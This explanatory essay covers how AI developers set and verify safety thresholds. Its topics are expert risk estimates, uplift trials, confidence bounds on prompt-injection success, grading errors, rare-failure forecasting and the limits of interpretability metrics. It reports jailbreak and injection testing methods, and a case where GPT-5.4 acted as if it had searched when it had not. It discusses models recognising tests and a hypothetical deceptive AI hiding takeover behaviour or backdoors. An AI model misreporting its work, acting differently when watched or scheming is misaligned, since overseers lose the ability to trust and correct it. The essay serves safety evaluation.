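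The experts estimated the chance of success for criminals who already had full access to the model, so the effect of safeguards would have to be calculated separately. If access raises the chance of success from 25% to 60%, at most about 36% of groups can have access, because 25% plus 36% of the additional 35 percentage points is roughly the tolerance of 37.5%. If access raises it only to 33%, the developer needs no safeguards to meet this tolerance. Two developers with the same model and tolerance could reach opposite conclusions about whether they need safeguards, depending on which group of experts they believed.

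Better instructions would remove some of the disagreement. The experts were unsure whether the model could solve each task reliably or only once, and unsure how well the company defended itself. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. But Murray and colleagues think the largest uncertainty may be about which tests matter in the real world, and they don't expect more puzzles of the same kind to help. They recommend uplift studies, which directly measure how much better people perform a task with AI.

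### Building a model of the whole attack

The malware study covered one step. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating the total harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
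2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, from past incidents and other records.
4. Choose a key risk indicator, usually a benchmark, for the quantities that AI might change.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at about five levels of performance on that benchmark.
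6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

In step 5, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Step 6 uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them. The result is an estimate such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year", which a developer can compare with its risk tolerance.

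The next table uses invented figures to show why the method separates the quantities. In this example, AI raises the chance of success at each of four steps only from 50% to 60%.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that all four steps succeed | 6.25% | 13% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
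| Expected damage per year | $63 million | $389 million |

Attacks become about twice as likely to succeed and three times as common, so the damage rises sixfold. A developer that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, therefore analyses changes in the effectiveness, volume and targets of attacks separately.

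To set a threshold, a developer would work backwards from each scenario's share of the overall risk tolerance, as for prompt injection, but would need many more estimates.

To test whether their review process catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that a specialist notices clearly wrong figures.

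A complete scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI also tried using language models as estimators, each with an invented professional background. In the malware study, the models' estimates were close to those of one of the two groups of human experts. Since the two groups disagreed, this closeness doesn't show the models were right.

The method's weaknesses matter most for catastrophes. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average outcome, so the total probably underestimates rare extreme losses. The researchers recommend modelling those losses separately. They also treat the quantities as largely independent, although they acknowledge that more people would attack if attacks were more likely to succeed.

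### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had reviewed the malware study, doubts that multiplying the steps gives a better answer than asking experts directly for the yearly damage. The number of attacks could rise sharply once they became profitable. Companies that were losing money would improve their defences, and attackers would run out of easy targets. Experts estimating a total can allow for these changes, which a fixed chain of multiplications can't do. Roger also thinks experts who know everything a developer has learned about a model will judge it better than experts who know only its benchmark scores.

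SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and to agree on, and that older research on elicitation favours breaking an estimate down. Roger called easier agreement a bad reason. He argued that experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that the organisers have hidden this disagreement by choosing the structure themselves. The researchers answered that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. An estimate of the total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know.

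Both sides acknowledged uncertainty, and SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches. Roger's objection matters more for deciding whether a model is within its tolerance, because the total risk has to stay below the limit and the feedback effects could change it severalfold. The step-by-step model is more useful for deciding which safeguard to improve. The researchers hope to eventually check the step-by-step estimates against direct ones, which seems the best use of both.

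*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, applies the direct approach to biosecurity. For the study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

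This is the kind of link between a test score and a level of harm that xAI's draft thresholds lacked. A regulator could use it to calculate how much risk safeguards must remove. If the regulator tolerated an increase of 0.5 percentage points (again an invented figure), safeguards on models with these capabilities would have to remove at least 0.7 of the 1.2 added points, or 58%.

### Checking forecasts against an experiment

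Such a calculation is only as accurate as its forecasts, and a later experiment let researchers test some related forecasts. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many would complete all three core tasks. The superforecasters in the title are people with a record of accurate predictions.

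| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the experiment found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate. Their group had only 17 members, and the differences between groups could be due to chance, so the result does not establish that specialists make worse forecasters. It is still a reason to include people with forecasting experience on such panels, and to treat any estimate of uplift as provisional until someone has measured the uplift.

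After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, and this range narrowed considerably in the second. A developer that based its threshold on 0.005% would start from a risk 200 times smaller than one that used 1%.

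Parry and colleagues also asked people how likely an outbreak would be if a future experiment found success rates of 5% without language models and 25% with them. The median forecast probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory corresponded to only about twice the risk. One likely reason is that the forecasts included laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, which don't depend on how much a novice can do. A developer can't assume that doubling the score in an experiment doubles the risk.

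### Anthropic's uplift cut-offs

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that a "real-world" uplift of at least 5 times would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable.

The trials were less realistic. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. Specialists from Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing the average score with Claude by the average score without it.

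| Model | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24–27% | 50–57% | About 2.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic acknowledged that writing a plan is a weak substitute for carrying one out, which also takes practical skill, materials and persistence. It still used similar cut-offs, to be cautious. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it described an eight-person laboratory pilot that found no sign of uplift.

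The cut-offs came from threat analysis, and Anthropic used an unpublished "probabilistic model" to relate uplift in a trial to uplift in the real world. Without that model, outsiders can't tell how much harm Anthropic was prepared to accept. If the ratio of scores equalled the ratio of success rates, and nothing else changed, an uplift of 2.8 times would increase harm by 1.8 times its existing level. In the worked example with 100 expected deaths a year, that would mean 180 extra deaths a year. A tolerance of 50 extra deaths a year would allow an uplift of only 1.5 times.

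The ratio also has practical problems. With a score of 25% in the comparison group, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached 5 in that trial. (Anthropic also had a cut-off based on the raw score.) The result was also sensitive to small changes. If the comparison group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Claude Opus 4's uplift would have been above 2.8. When Deloitte revised its grading criteria, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53.

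Claude Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the cut-off to rule out a dangerous level of help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic as calling this step "precautionary and provisional". The step was a reasonable response to such an uncertain result.

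Anthropic has since moved to qualitative judgements. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available before the results are. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

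Anthropic now distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". This cautious assumption avoids a dispute over whether the uplift is 2.5 or 2.9 times. But it establishes only that a model needs safeguards, not how much of an attacker's time they must take up.

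Anthropic still has to judge whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, and it relies heavily on specialists who question the model at length. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of its decision on Claude Mythos 5, objects that these evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The malware study's panel was about the same size, and its members disagreed on whether a very capable model would more than double an attacker's chances or hardly change them.

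## Showing that a measured value meets the threshold

A developer that has derived a maximum attack success rate still has to show that its system stays below it. A test score below the maximum doesn't show this, because the score is only an estimate. Suppose the maximum is 1% and the system's true rate is 2%. In a test of 100 independent attacks, the system would still have about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of a perfect score.

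The developer therefore needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate equals the bound would do this well or better in only 5% of repetitions of the test.

### The rule of three

The bound is easiest to calculate when no attack succeeds. If each of n independent attacks succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

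(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A developer that sees a few successes can still meet its threshold, but needs more trials:

| Rate to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no successes | With one success | With five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
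| 1% | About 300 | About 470 | About 1,050 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 10,500 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | About 105,000 |

Higher confidence requires more trials. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which compares models on maths problems that they almost always solve, gives an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate of models with no failures at an evaluation size of one million. That is 5.3 divided by a million, which is consistent with a two-sided 99% interval that leaves 0.5% on each side.

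The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the system will encounter in use. Both assumptions are doubtful in the best-known recent example.

### Claude Opus 5's zero

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. This doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero, although The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will face, the 95% upper bound on the share with a successful attack would be 3/129, or about 2.3%. Showing that an agent meets a threshold of 1% per scenario would take about 300 scenarios without a success.

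Anthropic can't lower the bound to 0.23% by counting the 1,290 attempts instead, because attempts at the same scenario are far from independent. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If those attempts had been independent, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. When one attempt at a scenario fails, the other nine will probably fail too, so they add little information. The cautious bound per attempt is therefore also 2.3%. Anthropic also can't pool its two results of zero successes, with and without extended thinking, because both come from the same scenarios.

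The scenarios were also not a random sample. Anthropic chose them for their high-quality attacks, written by professional red teamers. Attacks on most malicious web pages are probably less skilful, which would make the real rate lower. But the scenarios can't include a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet. The 2.3% therefore shows how little 129 trials could prove even under ideal conditions, and is not an estimate of Opus 5's vulnerability.

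The zero also depends on "auto mode", which combines Anthropic's prompt-injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Claude Cowork users without auto mode still have the probes, but Anthropic left that configuration out of the test, so neither published rate applies to them. With auto mode on, the older Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one of 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3.6% on its failure rate. The difference between one failure and none could easily be chance. The improvement in the model itself is much clearer. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, down from 81.

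Red teamers usually choose scenarios to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often the system fails. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls the first debug testing and the second acceptance testing. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a developer that has fixed a hundred jailbreaks can't tell from that number how far the attack success rate has fallen.

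### Errors in grading

The rule of three also assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a system's true rate of unsafe responses is exactly at the 0.1% threshold, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. In 3,000 trials, the grader would flag about 30 safe responses along with 3 unsafe ones, for a measured rate of 1.1%.

The developer could try to subtract the false alarms. Rearranging the formula for single attempts from Chouldechova and colleagues gives:

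true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With a measured rate of 1.1%, a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the true rate would be 0.11%. But if the false alarm rate is actually 0.8%, the true rate is 0.34%, and if it is 1.2%, the formula gives a negative rate. The correction is useless unless the developer knows the false alarm rate very precisely. Having people check every flagged response works much better, and there are only 33 to read.

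Missed successes are harder to deal with, because nobody reads the thousands of responses that the grader passes. If the grader detects only 80% of successes, the bound after a clean test rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8 × n), and showing a rate of 0.1% takes 3,750 trials instead of 3,000. The detection rate also needs evidence. A grader that recognises 45 of 50 known successes has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 80%, so a careful developer would plan for 80%. Zhao adds that using several graders doesn't solve the problem, because agreement between them can't reveal a bias they share. Someone has to audit a sample of responses independently.

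Some tests avoid much of this. In the browser scenarios, a program in the test environment checked whether each injection had succeeded. A program can verify that an agent sent a file to the wrong address, for example, but judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon takes expertise.

### Comparing rates from different tests

A developer that can't run thousands of trials may want to use someone else's test results. This works only if both tests use the same attacks, goals, number of attempts and grading. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The comparison used a single response to each request for the older method, but the most promising of 392 responses for the new one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova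 and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

They then sent plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a version of Meta's Llama 2. They collected 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries but with a different grader. Much of the apparent power of such methods may therefore come from the number of tries.

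The goals can differ too. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers it gets a higher attack success rate without doing any harm. Grading errors can also distort the comparison, even when everything else is equal. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because most of the grader's errors on the first system are failures counted as successes, while most of its errors on the second are missed successes.

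Developers' published results on prompt injection are rarely comparable. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four kinds of setting, some with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score on known attacks and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. Even results from one company can be hard to compare. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest browser safeguards, based on an automated attacker making 100 attempts in each environment. Opus 5's rate was zero, but it faced ten attempts with attacks from professionals. The drop therefore reflects both better protection and a different test.

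Another problem is that many tests reuse attacks developed against other models. For the coding tests of Opus 5, Anthropic trained the automated attacker on earlier models, then used it on Opus 5. Someone who developed attacks against Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic also cautions that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on one benchmark are not directly comparable, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against that model. More trials don't solve this problem, because even thirty thousand failed attempts with old attacks only show precisely how well the model resists those attacks. According to Anthropic, human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, so a test against adaptive attackers should include people.

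### Failures too rare to observe

Showing that a system meets a threshold of 1 failure in a million trials would take about three million trials without a failure, which is more than most developers can run and grade. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the rate of rare failures from far fewer tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may refuse a request nearly every time and still comply once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance that the model complies the request's elicitation probability. In a large deployment, most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. They found that these highest values grow predictably with the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

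The line is straight only after a transformation. If Q is the highest elicitation probability expected among n requests, then −ln(Q) falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The table illustrates this with invented figures and a factor of 0.6.

| Number of requests | −ln(Q) | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
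| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.3% |

The worst request in the test works once in a thousand tries, but a deployment with a hundred times as many requests should contain one that works about once in twelve tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten, because the average error was a factor of about 50. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but not to show that a rate of 0.05% meets a threshold of 0.1%. The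 method also assumes that the requests in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt.

A successor, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), directly estimates how often a model gives any harmful response, instead of using a single harmful sentence. The method alters the model's activations so that it complies much more often, and collects responses from this unsafe version. It then weights each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. For illustration, suppose 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those was 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate for the original is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 0.01%. Brute-force sampling from the original would need tens of thousands of responses to measure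 such a rate well. In the paper's experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. A simple paraphrase of one request about spreading xenophobia raised that chance from about 1 in a million to 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. A developer that tests each request in only one wording could miss almost all of the risk. Their method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader, and the experiments covered only small models answering single questions.

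*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders could use without access to the weights. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, each more severe than the last. If a tenth of prompts produce a long response, a tenth of those a very long one, and a tenth of those an extreme one, the extreme case has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues have so far applied this only to excessively long or repetitive output. They generate prompts artificially and warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

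*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model under conditions closer to real use. OpenAI takes earlier ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write the next response, and counts how often it misbehaves. After release, it checks these forecasts against actual use. Most were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but one was far too low. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, and the forecast was 1.7.

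Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better during it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Replay is again weak at detecting rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Ordinary conversations also contain few skilled attacks.

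### How far testing can go

Testing cannot practically demonstrate that an aircraft meets the US aviation limit of 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or over 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about software in 1993. For AI developers, testing becomes impractical at less strict thresholds, because a single trial can be long. If a campaign consists of 100 attempts, showing that the success rate is below 0.01% per campaign takes about 30,000 campaigns without a success, or three million attempts.

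A clean record also gives limited assurance that future trials will be clean. Suppose a developer initially considers every failure rate between 0% and 100% equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half for large n.

Prior evidence can help a developer draw a stronger conclusion. The next example uses invented figures to show how 300 clean trials should change the developer's confidence. It assumes that the true rate is either 0.01%, which is acceptable, or 1%, which is not.

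| Probability of the acceptable rate before the test | After 300 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

How convincing a test is depends on how much reason the developer already had to trust its safeguards. But a developer can also convince itself that a high starting probability is justified, so that probability needs its own evidence. Results for an earlier version can provide some of that evidence if little has changed. Zhao also mentions the system's design, containment and monitoring.

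Layered safeguards provide particularly useful evidence. If an attack has to get past two layers and each independently stops 99% of attacks, only 0.01% get through. If half of the attacks that beat one layer also beat the other, 0.5% get through, which is 50 times as many. Anthropic describes the two parts of auto mode as failing independently, since one checks incoming data and the other checks actions.

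A developer can test this directly by first running about 300 attacks against the outer layer. If none succeeds, the rate for that layer is below 1%. The developer then switches off the outer layer and tests the inner one with 300 attacks that are known to beat the outer layer, which red teamers would have to find separately. If none of these succeeds either, the combined rate is below 0.01%, after 600 trials instead of 30,000. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the combined result is at least 90%. The hard part is finding 300 different attacks that beat the outer layer and fairly represent all those that could.

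### A decision rule

A developer should deploy a system only if the upper confidence bound, rather than the measured rate, is below the sufficiency threshold. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a version of its customer-support assistant only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below a hypothetical 2.5% per billing dispute. The company could meet this threshold with about 120 conversations if none of them contained a serious failure.

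The next table applies the rule to a threshold of 1%, with invented results.

| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 3.0% | No |
| 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% | No |
| 80 of 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.96% | Yes |
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.63% | Yes |

A "no" doesn't mean the system is unsafe. The system with no successes in 100 attacks may be the best of the four, and its developer can run more trials to find out. The developer can also strengthen the safeguards or remove permissions from the agent.

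The developer should fix the threshold, the attacks, the number of trials and the grading method before the test. Otherwise it could keep testing until it gets a result it likes. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tests. After fixing a weakness, the developer also needs new attacks, because success against the old ones may show only that the system now resists those particular attacks.

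A passed test doesn't stay valid indefinitely. Zhao distinguishes changes to the system, to how people use it and to the grading, any of which can invalidate a result. In practice, a developer should retest or recalculate when:

- it changes the model, the system prompt, the filters or the tools the agent can use
- the agent gains many new users or starts doing a different kind of task
- exposure or the harm per success rises
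- red teamers or outsiders discover a new type of attack
- an audit finds that the grader missed successes.

Failures in actual use should also trigger a retest. Suppose a developer has shown that at most 0.1% of attacks succeed and expects 1,000 attacks a year, or at most one success a year on average. If three attacks succeed in the first three months, either the developer has had very bad luck (the chance is about 1 in 460) or one of its estimates is wrong. The developer should restrict the agent while it finds out which, especially if attackers could do serious harm before a fix is ready.

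## What explained variance would have to reach

An upper confidence bound works for attacks because a tester can count how many succeed. Explained variance doesn't count failures, so someone would have to show how the chance of missing a dangerous behaviour falls as explained variance rises before they could derive a sufficiency threshold for it. Nobody seems to have done so, and there are good reasons to doubt that the two are closely related.

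Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective of a sparse autoencoder, which in words is:

average squared error + λ × total strength of the active components

Training minimizes this sum. A larger λ makes reconstructions use fewer components at once but also makes them less accurate. A developer can therefore raise explained variance by allowing more active components, so 90% with 20 active components is much harder to reach than 90% with 300.

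### Disagreements over the formula

Korznikov and colleagues, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, divide the average squared error by the total variance of the activations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the average squared error with the variance of the error. Suppose the total variance is 200 and every reconstruction is off by the same vector, with a squared length of 20. Explained variance is one minus the ratio, so the first formula gives 0.90. The second gives a perfect 1, because an error that never changes has no variance.

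Heimersheim also found a difference in the order of averaging. He prefers to add up the errors over all samples and divide by the total variance. The software package SAELens and SAEBench calculated a ratio for each sample and then averaged the ratios. For example, if two activations have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 10, and each has a squared error of 5, pooling them gives 1 − 10/110, or 0.91. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.73, because the poor result on the small activation counts as much as the good result on the large one.

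The gap can be large in practice too. In one experiment, Heimersheim sorted a small model's activations into 4,096 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. On one layer, this explained 80% of the variance by one calculation and 72% by another. In the discussion on *stefanhex's shortform*, Heimersheim's forum page, a reader who tried to repeat the experiment reported 60% or 72%, depending on the formula. Heimersheim points out that the choice hardly matters for comparing autoencoders, provided that everyone uses the same formula. But with a threshold of 75%, the choice would determine whether Heimersheim's own result passed.

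The clustering experiment also shows how weak the usual baseline is. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that explained variance compares the reconstruction with always guessing the average activation. Clustering gives each activation only one label, yet it explained 72–87% of the variance with the corrected formula, while sparse autoencoders often exceed 90%. If the baseline were clustering at 80%, an autoencoder at 90% would have explained only half of the remaining variance.

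### Disagreements over the baseline

Explained variance also treats all errors of the same size alike, although some affect the model's output much more than others. Loss recovered avoids this problem, but it depends even more on the baseline. In the next table, the original model has a loss of 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.3. The figures are illustrative.

| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Loss recovered |
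|---|---|---|
| The same model with the layer set to zero | 12.0 | 97% |
| Prediction from word frequencies alone | 7.0 | 94% |
| Prediction from the previous word alone | 5.0 | 90% |
| An earlier, weaker model | 2.6 | 50% |

Setting a layer to zero can destroy the model's ability to predict text, so almost anything scores well by comparison. *Dmitry's Koan* gives an extreme example. Statistics on sequences of up to three or four words account for almost all of the improvement in loss between an untrained model and an 80-billion-parameter Llama model. A personal computer can compute these statistics without machine learning, and few people would accept them as an explanation of how Llama works.

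Most of what makes a model impressive may therefore lie in the last few per cent of its performance. One estimate, to which Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind responded, is that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to one of the two word-based baselines, would reduce it to GPT-3.5's level. If that is right, a tool that scores 97% could explain none of the abilities that GPT-4 has and GPT-3.5 lacks.

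### Behaviour that appears once in a million inputs

Even with an agreed formula and a demanding baseline, both scores would still be averages. In *vojtakovarik's shortform*, a page of short forum posts, Vojta Kovarik illustrates the problem with a hypothetical superintelligent AI that has harmful goals but acts as a helpful assistant except in situations where it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for essentially all of the loss, yet using the AI would still be fatal.

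A rare behaviour has little effect on the score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model behaves well on all but one input in a million, and that an explanation predicts it perfectly on the ordinary inputs but no better than the baseline on the rare one. Loss recovered is then 99.9999%. If the error on the rare input were a hundred times larger, the score would still be 99.99%. With the original error size, an explanation could miss a thousand separate behaviours this rare and still meet a 99.9% threshold. An agent that carries out 100 million tasks a year would encounter each of them about 100 times.

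Raising the threshold to 99.9999% wouldn't help much, because a test of 100,000 inputs would probably not include the rare input, and the measured score would then be 100%. A model that waits for a real opportunity might never encounter one in testing, however large the test. Kovarik concludes that the metric could detect a misaligned superintelligence only if researchers explained 100% of the loss on all possible inputs.

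He allows one exception, for running the explanation in place of the system. If the explanation contains only the helpful assistant, the hidden behaviour is gone. But this is far beyond current methods. When EleutherAI tried to rewrite a single layer of a language model in natural language, the model's performance fell sharply.

Commenters on Kovarik's post objected that nobody intends to use the score as an alarm. Researchers hope to understand the model's internal workings well enough to find the part that evaluates whether the model can take over. Another use of this understanding is anomaly detection, where a monitor flags any new behaviour the existing explanation doesn't cover.

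The discussion also contains a more direct defence of high scores. Researchers would probably have to understand the model's main reasoning to explain 99.9% of the loss in terms that people truly understand. In typical accounts of deceptive AI, the model thinks about its deception on a fairly large share of inputs, not only when it acts. If, for example, it considered on one input in 50 whether anyone was watching, an explanation that left this out would probably fall short of 99.9%. The defence assumes that researchers have checked the explanation with a method such as causal scrubbing, which tests whether the parts of a model play the roles that the explanation gives them.

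The objection is that the missing 0.1% could be the part that matters. Someone might have planted a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger), or the model might have manipulated its own training. The defence is much weaker against a backdoor than against a scheming model, because a backdoor needs no reasoning on ordinary inputs and so leaves little to find there.

The defence also applies only to explanations that people understand, and a sparse autoencoder can score highly without anyone knowing what its components stand for. Using written interpretations of components, EleutherAI identified fewer than half of the active components in arbitrary text. It correctly identified 90% of the inactive ones, but producing coherent text required about 99.9%. In an illustrative dictionary of 100,000 components, 90% means about 10,000 false activations for each word, and 99.9% means about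 100. This is one of the few cases where researchers have worked out how high an interpretability score must be for a given purpose, although that purpose was coherent text, not safety.

### Tests of whether a high score is useful

In a better-known practical test from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

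They compared detectors built on the autoencoder's components with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector with one component couldn't even fit its training examples. One with about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

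Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. These probes did significantly worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the variance the autoencoder left unexplained included information about harmful intent. The autoencoders did help the team discover that accidental formatting differences in its data revealed which requests were harmful, but the team still gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

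Korznikov and colleagues have since tested what autoencoders leave out, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. The most common features appeared in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of sparse autoencoder each reached an explained variance of about 71%. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features and missed nearly all of the rare ones.

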